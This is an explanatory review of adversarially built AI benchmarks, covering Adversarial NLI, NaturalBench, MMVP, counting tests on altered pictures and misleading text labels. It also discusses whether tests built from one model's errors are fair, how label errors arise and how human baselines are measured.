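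### Simple tests that larger models still failed

The model that scored 49.6% on round 3 in Gupta and colleagues' tests scored about 92% on ordinary inference questions. Some challenge sets were easier. On Breaking NLI, which replaces single words in a sentence, the best score was 97.9%, and models of very different sizes and designs did well. The best sentiment-analysis models they tested also did well on the sentiment challenge sets.

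Gupta and colleagues studied the effect of size more closely on a different task, deciding whether two forum questions mean the same thing. They used 53 small tests, each of a single ability, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. All 19 of their models scored above 89% on the standard test set. On the small tests, average accuracy was as low as 51% for one of the smallest models. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by ten points when the model grew. No model exceeded 60% on seven of the tests. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

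Gupta and colleagues also used contrast sets, groups of nearly identical questions with different answers. A model passes a group only if it answers every question correctly, which is hard to do by matching words. The instruction-trained version of T5 did much worse on this measure than on the original questions, and writing out its reasoning did not help. They concluded that size helps but does not solve the problem. This holds for the fine-tuned models they tested, which had at most 13 billion parameters, but it is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and have had extensive training in reasoning.

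### AdversarialQA and moving targets

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues applied model-in-the-loop collection to reading comprehension in *Beat the AI* (2020). Writers saw a Wikipedia paragraph, asked a question about it and marked the answer in the text. They beat the model if its answer overlapped too little with theirs. The dataset, AdversarialQA, contains 36,000 questions, a third written against each of BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, one of the models that AddSent had fooled.

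Questions written against a weak model helped train a stronger one. Bartolo and colleagues collected questions that RoBERTa could not answer after training on SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 39.9 F1 on these questions after retraining on ones written against BiDAF, an older and weaker model, and 41.0 after retraining on ones written against RoBERTa itself. RoBERTa evidently shared weaknesses that writers had found in BiDAF.

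Perez and colleagues also tested their six models on AdversarialQA. F1 ranged from 38.4 to 56.4 with no examples in the prompt, and from 58.0 to 68.5 with the best choice of examples, where the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 again scored highest. Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 42.4 to 66.0.

Much of a gain this large probably comes from the format of the answers. F1 penalises extra words, so a ten-word sentence that contains the correct two-word answer scores only 0.33. A few dozen solved examples show the model how short its answers should be. The shortest examples worked best for all six models, which fits this explanation, although a prompt can also hold more examples when they are short. Either way, the scores without examples understate how well the models read.

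The questions in AdversarialQA and Adversarial NLI target the weaknesses of models from 2019 or earlier. Nie and colleagues expected fixed tests to become too easy, so they proposed collecting new rounds indefinitely. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, did this for inference, reading comprehension, sentiment and hate speech. When a better model replaces the old target, people write a new set of questions against it. This can keep the test difficult as models improve, but scores from different rounds can't be compared directly, because a model that gets 50% on a new round may be much better than one that got 50% on the last.

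## Do current vision-language models fail on newly chosen everyday images?

Current vision-language models still fail on newly chosen everyday images, though less often than in 2024. The best encoders have caught up with people on ImageNet-A, but models did far worse than people on other pictures chosen for later tests. On NaturalBench, which uses unmodified photographs, people got 92.1% of question groups entirely right and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 55.1%. Some 2026 models still get about half of the pictures of altered objects wrong, such as a dog with five legs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro counts the parts of altered objects about as well as those of normal ones.

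The newness of the pictures explains little of this. Ramachandran and colleagues also tested their chat models on ImageNetV2, whose builders collected new pictures without looking for hard ones. GPT-4o scored 5.6 points lower there than on ImageNet, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored one point higher. The much larger failures come from pictures that someone chose or altered with a weakness of models in mind.

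### How NaturalBench pairs photographs and questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) starts from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Its builders searched for pairs of photographs that two existing models, CLIP and BLIP-2, mix up. Each of these models gives a photograph $i$ and a caption $t$ a similarity score $S(i,t)$. For two photographs $i_0$ and $i_1$ with captions $t_0$ and $t_1$, the model matches them correctly if both true pairings score higher than both false ones:

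$$\min\{S(i_0,t_0),\,S(i_1,t_1)\} > \max\{S(i_0,t_1),\,S(i_1,t_0)\}.$$

The builders kept pairs that broke this condition, which tend to be similar in both appearance and meaning. They collected about 2,000 pairs, and annotators discarded about 800 in which one caption fit both photographs.

ChatGPT then wrote two questions from the captions alone. The answer to the first had to be "yes" for one caption and "no" for the other, and the second had to reverse those answers. Some pairs of questions are two-option multiple choice instead. Two annotators looked at the photograph and either answered each question or marked it unanswerable. The builders kept a question only if both annotators agreed on the correct answer. They repeated the process with DOCCI, a collection whose captions run to more than 100 words, and ended up with 7,600 English items in 1,900 groups of four. Another 2,400 items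 are in Chinese and Hindi.

An invented group shows how the scoring works. Suppose a girl feeds a goat while a boy watches in the first photograph, and the boy feeds it while the girl watches in the second. The correct answers are:

| Question | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the girl feeding the goat? | Yes | No |
| Is the boy feeding the goat? | No | Yes |

Now suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" to the first question for photograph 2 but gets the other three answers right. Its plain accuracy is 75%. Question accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly for both photographs, which is 50% here. Image accuracy is the share of photographs for which both questions are answered correctly, which is also 50%. Group accuracy requires all four answers to be right, so the model scores zero on this group.

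A model that guesses at random has a one-in-two chance on each answer. It gets both answers to a question right a quarter of the time, and all four answers with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6.3\%.$$

A model that ignores the photographs and always gives a question the same answer, such as "yes", does even worse. Its group accuracy is zero because it must get one of the two photographs wrong.

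Older vision-language tests often reward guessing without looking at the image. In MME, for example, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. NaturalBench trained GPT-3.5 on half the questions from each of six popular tests, without the images, and tested it on the other half. GPT-3.5 did much better than chance and sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, which was trained with the images. After the same training on NaturalBench's own questions, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

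### What models and people score on NaturalBench

The builders tested 55 models and had a separate group of three people answer the questions. This selection covers most of the range.

| | Single answers | Same question, both photographs | Same photograph, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
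| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 64.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4V | 75.0% | 52.5% | 56.1% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

People lead o3 by 37 points in accuracy on whole groups but by only 11.4 points on single answers. Even so, o3 gets 13.9% of single answers wrong, compared with 2.5% for people, so it makes between five and six times as many mistakes.

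Earlier models lost many groups by repeating themselves. They favoured "yes" on yes-or-no questions and "B" on multiple-choice ones, whatever the photograph showed. To measure this, *NaturalBench* uses the probabilities that a model gives to the two possible answers, $a_0$ and $a_1$, to question $q$ about image $i$. The model picks $a_0$ if

$$P(a_0 \mid q,i) - P(a_1 \mid q,i) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is normally zero. The builders adjusted $\tau$ for each group until the model gave each answer twice. Group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6% for GPT-4o and from 14.4% to 49.7% for LLaVA-1.5. The models had often ranked the photographs correctly but set the bar for "yes" too low. These higher scores are not achievable in practice, because the adjustment uses the fact that each answer is right exactly twice. Only six arrangements of the answers satisfy that rule, so guessing would score 16.7%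 instead of 6.3%.

By 2025 the tendency to repeat answers had probably faded. If o3's mistakes fell at random, its 86.1% accuracy on single answers would give about 74% on pairs and 55% on groups, which is almost exactly what it scored. The same calculation for LLaVA-1.5 gives 47% for the same question on both photographs and 23% for groups, well above its actual 39.6% and 14.8%. This calculation is rough because some groups are harder than others, but it suggests that o3 mostly fails by misjudging particular photographs. The harder questions tend to involve comparisons or which way something faces, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?"

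A larger language model improves accuracy even when the type of image encoder stays the same. As the language model in Qwen2-VL grows from 1.5 to 7 to 72 billion parameters, group accuracy rises from 23.4% to 29.1% to 36.9%. Training GPT-4o on half of NaturalBench raised its score on the other half by about ten points, but it still scored far below people.

The gap between models and people on NaturalBench has narrowed from 66 points for GPT-4V to 37 for o3, the newest and best model in these results. Because o3 dates from 2025, the leading models of late 2026 may well be closer to people.

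### MMVP: pictures that CLIP can barely tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a test made of pictures that look different to people but nearly the same to CLIP. To find such pictures automatically, its builders compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without any captions. They measured how alike two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are by their cosine similarity,

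$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. The pictures came from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, two existing collections, and the builders did not alter them.

The researchers chose 150 pairs of pictures and wrote 300 simple questions about details that CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing passes 25%. Most of the models scored lower than that. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart tends to give the same answer for both, which fails the pair because the correct answers differ. GPT-4V and Google's Gemini beat chance, but GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people.

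People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. That figure seems to count single questions rather than pairs. If so, and if their errors were independent, people would answer both questions correctly in about 92% of pairs, which hardly changes the comparison.

The builders also tested whether bigger or better-trained CLIP-type encoders solve the problem. They sorted the questions into nine kinds, rewrote them as captions, and had each encoder match two captions to two pictures. OpenAI's original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs, and the best of ten encoders matched 39.3%. Larger encoders and more data clearly helped with only two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. No encoder matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs on orientation. With so few pairs of each kind, one lucky match can change a score by almost seven percentage points, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

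Higher resolution helped a lot on ImageNet-A but did not help here. The original SigLIP scored 37.8% with pictures 224 pixels wide and 37.0% at 384 pixels, and another encoder lost 4.5 points. More pixels may do little for a question about which way a dog faces if the encoder's training never required it to record that, since a caption such as "a dog on a beach" is correct for either direction.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two chat models built on CLIP's encoder, did badly on the same kinds of question as CLIP, and their scores correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7 across the nine kinds. The correlation doesn't prove that the encoder caused the failures, because some kinds of question might be hard for any model. But feeding LLaVA a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features improved its answers about visual details, which is fairly good evidence that the encoder was part of the problem. Too much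 DINOv2 made the model worse at following instructions, although alternating the two sets of features avoided this.

These results establish that the gap was wide in January 2024. The leading models have changed a great deal since GPT-4V, so the results don't show whether the gap remains.

### Familiar objects with an extra part

Other researchers alter a well-known object so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had an image generator draw ordinary animals and then add a leg to each. After checking the pictures by hand, they kept 91 animals, including 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Their test, VLMBias, also covers logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. All the altered pictures come from generators, image editing or computer code, so none is a natural adversarial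 example in the strict sense.

The questions are neutral, for instance "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. They averaged 2.12% accuracy on the altered animals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right. Average accuracy across all seven subjects was 17.05%, and about three quarters of the answers would have been right for the ordinary object.

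Parts of VLMBias are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. Not all of the errors behind the models' 17.05% score were therefore on easy questions. The animal images are a clearer case of failure on an easy task, because small numbers of legs are easy to count. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, and it reached 95.26% on leg counting. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the extra leg, but the models did not use it in their answers. In MMVP, by contrast, the encoder itself seems to lose the detail.

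Later models do better on parts of the same test. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that scores rose from 12.1% with GPT-4.1 to 33.1% with GPT-5.2 on the logos, and from 0% to 35.7% on the game boards. Three other tests from 2026 use new pictures.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which compares edited pictures with their originals. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on the originals and 15.1% on the edited versions. When it was wrong, it nearly always gave the answer that fits the unedited object. On industrial pictures, though, GPT-5 did better after the edits (85.1%) than before them (72.6%).

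*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of generated pictures, each made up of a normal and an abnormal version. A third of the pairs involve counting. In the others, the abnormal picture shows something like a blue banana or a mouse hunting a cat. On the abnormal counting pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% with yes-or-no questions and 79% with multiple choice, while GPT-5.4 scored 61% and 48%.

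The 96% somewhat overstates how well Gemini does. A typical yes-or-no question is "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", so the right answer is "yes" for the normal picture and "no" for the abnormal one. A model that tends to answer "no" will score higher on the abnormal pictures and lower on the normal ones, where Gemini scored only 87%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and on those Gemini scored 80% for normal counting pictures and 79% for abnormal ones. Some of those questions give the model a hint by asking what is unusual about the picture. Even so, Gemini scored seven points lower on all 300 abnormal pictures than on the normal ones.

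*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) pairs normal generated pictures with altered ones, such as a parrot with four legs or a cottage with three chimneys. Most of the counts in its 554 pairs are small, to make counting itself easy, and a person checked every picture. Sixteen models, choosing among four options, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

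| Test and subject | Altered pictures | Model | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias, animal legs | Generated and edited | Average of five, 2025 | 100% | 2.1% |
| PriVE-Bench, counting | Edited | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| PriVE-Bench, counting | Edited | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| CDH-Bench, counting, multiple choice | Generated | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 48% |
| CDH-Bench, counting, multiple choice | Generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 79% |
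| CounterCount, multiple choice | Generated | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

People scored 97.5% on CounterCount's altered pictures, 48 points above the models' average, but the comparison favours people in two ways. Their score comes from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. They had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures. Neither advantage can account for the gap. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures were altered and told them to count only what was visible, average accuracy rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

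In about 77% of the errors, the models gave the usual number for the object, such as two legs for the four-legged parrot. They were also more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one, giving the usual number about two thirds of the time when parts were missing and 22% to 36% of the time when there were extra parts.

As with VLMBias, the models already contained some of the information. Alzahrani and colleagues examined two models and found that attention to the counted parts was higher when the answer was correct. Artificially raising this attention improved accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. Even that small gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

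CounterCount's main results come from models with reasoning turned off, so they may understate what the models can do. Turning it on raised the scores of four open models by 3.8 points on average. Reasoning mattered more in Chen and colleagues' tests of the Qwen3-VL family, where the reasoning version with 2 billion parameters scored 53.2% on abnormal pictures, compared with 50.8% for the ordinary version with 32 billion.

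Larger models have not consistently done better. Scores for the ordinary Qwen3-VL models rose from 36.2% at 2 billion parameters to 50.8% at 32 billion, and most of the open families in CounterCount also improved with size. But Vo and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones in two older families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. A larger model may identify what is in the picture more accurately, but it may also have learned the usual answer more strongly, which can lead it to give that answer even when the picture shows something different.

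The gap on altered objects has therefore narrowed for some models and nearly closed for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of counting questions. It remained wide for Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning. These failures matter less in everyday use than those on NaturalBench, because almost every real dog has four legs and a model that answers "four" by default will nearly always be right. They matter most where people use a model to find abnormalities, as in medical scans or factory inspection.

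### Misleading words in the picture

A written word can also mislead a model, for example if someone sticks a label reading "dog" on a cat's basket. Jia and colleagues tested this in their 2026 audit of 22 vision-language models, which included several versions of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2. They used three kinds of difficult picture besides ImageNet-A:

- **Photographs of real labels.** RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories, each with a misleading printed or handwritten label attached. The photographs are unedited, but someone arranged the scene.
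- **Edited photographs.** ImageNet-typo adds the name of a wrong class to ordinary ImageNet pictures.
- **Generated pictures.** These contain no misleading words. They come from prompts tuned to fool a classifier, for instance one for green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day.

The versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel attacks scored 31.6% on RTA-100, below standard CLIP, and they also did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A. Training a model to ignore tiny changes in pixels evidently does not teach it to ignore a word in an image, which is large and easy to read. Standard CLIP was weak on the generated pictures, scoring 38.25%. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all the tests.

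Heatmaps of the regions that influenced each prediction show that CLIP's attention moved from the object to the text when a misleading label was in view, which suggests why the labels work. The hardened versions spread their attention more evenly but still responded to the words. Jia and colleagues attribute this to training on web images. That is plausible, since a word printed in a web picture often appears in its caption too, so reading it is an easy way to find the right match. BLIP-2 and SigLIP 2 relied on the text less, and did so mainly when the object was hard to make out.

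These results come from image encoders and fairly small models that answer questions about pictures. A large chat model could read the label, recognise the cat and work out that the label is wrong. The audit included none of the leading chat models, so it does not show how often they do this.

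## Does choosing examples that fool a model make the test unfair?

The test is unfair to the model whose errors were used to choose the examples, and to other models built from the same pretrained network. It is much less clearly unfair to the rest. Unrelated networks also failed almost completely on ImageNet-A, even though people could label the photographs, and selection alone can't explain that result. But selection does make close comparisons between models unreliable, and it fills a dataset with wrong and disputed labels unless people check the examples carefully.

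### A test made of another model's mistakes

A model scores zero on a test made only of its own mistakes, whether it is usually right 99% of the time or 60%, so we learn nothing from the filter model's own score. The useful evidence is whether other models fail on the same examples, whether later models still fail, and whether people find the examples easy.

Suppose that models A and B each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 images, and a builder keeps A's errors as a new test. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of images that each model gets wrong, B's accuracy on the new test is

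$$1 - \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A|}.$$

If the two models share 600 of their 1,000 errors, B scores 40% on the images A got wrong. If their errors are independent, B misses one in ten of these images, the same rate as on the full set, and scores 90%. A scores zero either way, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set. A third model with 2,000 errors, twice as many, would score 80% if its errors were independent of A's, and would beat B if B shared 600 errors with A. The score therefore depends on how much a model's errors overlap with A's, as well as on how accurate the model is.

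A large overlap can also arise because some images are hard to make out, rather than because the models share a special weakness. Suppose 1,000 of the images are blurred, and each model has a 55% chance of missing a blurred image and a 5% chance of missing any other. Each model still makes about 1,000 errors. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they will share about 325 of them, and B will score about 68% on A's errors instead of 90%. High human accuracy on the same images helps to rule out this explanation.

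*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* describes earlier studies of whether models make the same errors. One found that independently trained models share many more errors than their accuracy predicts. Another used a version of ImageNet with 16 classes and found that convolutional networks made very similar errors to one another, but that their errors matched people's barely more often than expected by chance. So the images that many networks get wrong are mostly not the ones that people get wrong. A third found more varied errors among models trained on different data or with different objectives. Newer encoders may therefore do better on ImageNet-A partly because they make different mistakes from a ResNet-50, as well as fewer.

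### How far ImageNet-A's photographs fooled other networks

If other networks' errors had been independent of the filter's, those networks would have scored about as well on ImageNet-A as on all the photographs the builders downloaded. Nobody has published their score on all the downloads, but the two filter networks recognised or half recognised 89% of the dragonfly photographs. The filter networks used ten crops of each picture, so a network using one crop would have done worse, but surely far better than 2%.

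The scores were far below that. VGG-16, an older design, got 2.63%, the shallower ResNet-18 got 1.15%, and the very small SqueezeNet got 1.12%. The newly trained ResNet-50 did about as well as these, even though it shares the filter's design and training images. With scores this close to zero, any extra penalty for that similarity would be hard to see.

Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to be surprised by this. Pixel changes computed to fool one model mostly fool only models from the same family. In one filtered language dataset, the questions that fooled BERT also did not reliably fool GPT-1, a weaker model.

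The failure also persisted for some time. Peychev and colleagues ran 962 image classifiers on ImageNet-A in 2023, and 801 of them scored below 30%. Many of these models are probably close variants, so this is much weaker evidence than 801 independent tests would be. It still shows that the weakness extended beyond the two networks used to filter the images.

### The penalty for the target model in Adversarial NLI

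Adversarial NLI shows the penalty more clearly, because its writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. Nie and colleagues trained both models in stages and tested them on every round. The table marks the models that the writers were trying to fool.

| Model | Learned from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary data | 0.0% (target) | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
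| RoBERTa | Ordinary data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| BERT | Also round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| RoBERTa | Also round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% (target) | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| BERT | Also rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| RoBERTa | Also rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% (target) | 91.0% |

RoBERTa always beats BERT by more than four points on the ordinary MultiNLI questions, but on the rounds written to fool RoBERTa, it scores 13 points below a BERT trained on the same earlier rounds. RoBERTa had also trained on some fact-checking claims, which makes the reversal a little more striking. Ranking the two models by round 3 alone would put them in the wrong order.

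A score of about 20% is well below chance, so the model must have tended towards particular wrong answers. Choosing examples that the model got wrong can't fully explain this, because the RoBERTa trained only on ordinary data also scored below chance on rounds 2 and 3, although no examples were chosen to fool it. The writers had evidently found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general, only some of which BERT shared.

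More training did not fully remove the penalty. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on round 3 and BERT 43.5%, although RoBERTa was still five points ahead on MultiNLI.

### Changing the filter model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of different filters on the same test sets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, which deletes questions that a simple classifier answers easily. They filtered two inference test sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, using embeddings from each of 18 pretrained models in turn. Then they fine-tuned all 18 models separately and tested each one on every filtered version.

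Filtering made the tests harder for every model, and filtering with stronger models made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. On the commonsense tests, most models stayed well above chance, perhaps because those tests were harder to begin with and had fewer easy questions for a simple classifier to find.

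Almost every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when the filter used the same pretrained network as the model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model rose, although chance alone would have produced some rises. The comparison covers only exact matches between filter and model, so it does not show whether filtering with a large RoBERTa also handicaps a small one.

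The rankings were unstable even among models unrelated to the filter. On MultiNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% after strong filtering. If 1,000 questions remained, chance would move each score by about three points either way, enough to change the models' order. Phang and colleagues accept that chance may fully explain the instability. Their other explanation is that filtered data is a poor basis for ranking models at all. Under either explanation, a difference of two or three points on a filtered test means little. On the commonsense tests, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to score higher.

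On three of the four tests, the weakest models did slightly better as the filter grew stronger, possibly because weak models follow simple rules. A weak filter deletes the questions that such a rule gets right and leaves the ones where it misleads, so other weak models do worse than guessing on what remains. A stronger filter gets many of those misleading questions right and deletes them too.

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI after training them on SNLI and MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, the large RoBERTa scored well below it, and only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. This fits the results of Nie and colleagues, but only two of the 18 models had been targets, too few to measure well how much being a target lowers a model's score.

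### Filtering collects bad labels

When a model's answer differs from an image's label, sometimes the model is right and the label is wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are mislabelled, and the model never agrees with a wrong label. If it gets 90% of the correctly labelled images right, it makes 990 real errors, and the 100 mislabelled images are counted as errors too. Mislabelled images then make up 9% of the counted errors but only 1% of all the images. If the model gets 98% right, it makes 198 real errors, and mislabelled images make up about a third of the total. A more accurate filter model therefore collects a larger share of mislabelled images, so a dataset builder who filters with a model from 2026 has to check the results much more carefully than one who used a ResNet-50.

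The experiment by Phang and colleagues shows the same pattern. Every test question in SNLI and MultiNLI has labels from five people, at least three of whom agree. The questions that AFLite deleted in its first pass had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Among the questions it kept, agreement fell as the filter model got stronger. These questions may be hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. Filtering with several different models at once might penalise models more evenly, but it would still keep disproportionately many disputed questions, because every filter did.

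Ordinary tests contain many such questions. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI questions on which Llama 3.1 405B's answer differed from the official label, and found some room for interpretation in every one. One question pairs the premise that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit" with the hypothesis that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, and the model answered neutral. Of 100 people who labelled the pair for a later project, ChaosNLI, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. On another question, 66 of the 100 people chose the model's answer over the official label.

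ChaosNLI covers about 1,500 MultiNLI questions. Replacing the official labels with the majority view of the 100 people changes 32% of the labels and raises the Llama model's score from 64.0% to 69.7%. These questions are much harder for models than MultiNLI as a whole, so it is certainly not true that a third of all MultiNLI labels are wrong. The 40 errors may be unrepresentative for the same reason, since the examples that Madaan and colleagues print come from ChaosNLI. Disputed labels can also inflate a model's score, when its answer matches an official label that most people would reject.

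For images, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a relabelling of 31,250 pictures from 625 ImageNet classes. Annotators could give each picture several labels or none. About 38% received more than one label and 4% received none. For nearly one picture in ten, annotators gave other labels but not the original one.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
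|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | +8.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

The chat models gained the most, and the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from nearly 14 points to under 8. EVA-02 had probably learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers, including their mistakes. When the new annotators chose a single label that differed from the original, GPT-4o agreed with them 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

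The gains are somewhat overstated. The scoring counts any answer as correct for the 4% of pictures with no valid label, which could account for up to four percentage points of a weak model's gain. The new labels also contain errors. The team rechecked pictures where the new labels no longer included the original one and GPT-4o gave a different answer from the new label. In about half of them, annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

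### Labels in the adversarial datasets themselves

The relabelled ImageNet pictures and the MultiNLI questions come from ordinary tests, so these error rates don't apply to ImageNet-A or Adversarial NLI. People checked every example in those two sets, whereas Phang and colleagues used AFLite without a human check.

Peychev and colleagues adapted an automatic method of sorting errors to ImageNet-A. Overlapping classes, such as "tusker" and "African elephant", explained less than 0.8% of any model's errors there, compared with up to 8.5% on ImageNet. The builders' choice of distinct classes had evidently worked, though less well for similar classes that don't overlap. For some models, up to 47% of the errors on animals and other living things were between classes that an untrained person might confuse, so a fair number of the mistakes are more understandable than labelling a Persian cat as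 a candle. The method compares lists of classes, however, so it can't detect a photograph with a plainly wrong label.

In Adversarial NLI, checkers disagreed with the writer on far more pairs than the 3% or 4% that an expert found debatable. In round 3, the first two checkers agreed with the writer 83.9% of the time. Nie and colleagues kept a pair for testing only if at least one of the two agreed, so exactly one must have disagreed on about 32% of the pairs. The figure for round 1 is 28%.

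Not all of these disagreements are label errors. Some checkers were probably careless, and the expert, who reviewed existing labels, accepted nearly all of them. The agreement rate is close to the 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI, although the comparison favors Adversarial NLI because its test sets leave out the pairs on which the checkers overruled the writer. Still, people did not find the test hopelessly unclear, even though its questions were written to fool a model.

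### How good are the human scores?

Selection can also inflate the human score. Suppose a model and a person each get 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, independently of each other. A builder keeps the model's 1,000 errors and drops the 100 that the person also missed. On the remaining 900 questions the model scores zero and the person scores 100%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. A second person with the same error rate, whose mistakes are independent of both the model's and the first person's, would score about 90%. Builders have to remove questions that people can't answer, but they should use different people to measure the human score.

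ImageNet-A's human score of about 90% is a weak basis for comparison because it is an estimate for graduate students, and graduate students also picked the photographs, keeping those that looked clear to them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how they made the estimate or give a sample size.

Nie and colleagues give no human accuracy for Adversarial NLI, but the checkers' votes allow a rough estimate. The test label is always the writer's, and a single checker agreed with it about 84% of the time on round 3. This estimate is probably too high, because the builders discarded every pair on which both checkers disagreed with the writer. Even at 84%, one paid crowdworker is only about 12 points above the best open model described earlier, which scored 72.2%. A careful expert would presumably do much better than 84%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which human the model is compared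 with.

Shankar and colleagues compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2 much more carefully. Their five participants practised on 3,000 images, shared a 400-page guide to distinguishing the classes, and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. Each participant then labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together so that nobody knew which set an image came from. An answer counted as correct if it named any object in the picture.

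| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model on ImageNet | 95.5% | 89.6% |

Even among people with the same training, accuracy varied by more than five points, so no single number is "human level". The more reliable result is that each person's scores on the two sets were within one point of each other, while every model in the study dropped by 5 to 8 points. This suggests the second set was about as clear as the first, since being good at ImageNet's peculiar list of classes would not by itself explain why people did equally well on both.

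The study is limited because all five participants were among its authors and were unusually motivated. Three of them had also labelled the test images earlier, though they waited six months before the trial to let their memories fade. The most accurate participant on ImageNet was one of the two who had never seen the images, so memory probably did little to raise the scores.

### The same pictures with different answer formats

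The answer format can change a model's score by more than most of the differences in this debate. The 2026 relabelling team gave GPT-4o 625 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class. With four options and random wrong answers, it chose the original label 99.6% of the time. When the wrong answers were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, it scored 90.7%. With all 1,000 class names to choose from, it scored 74.7%. Choosing wrong answers based on another model's confusions is itself a kind of adversarial selection, and it lowered GPT-4o's score by about nine points on the same pictures.

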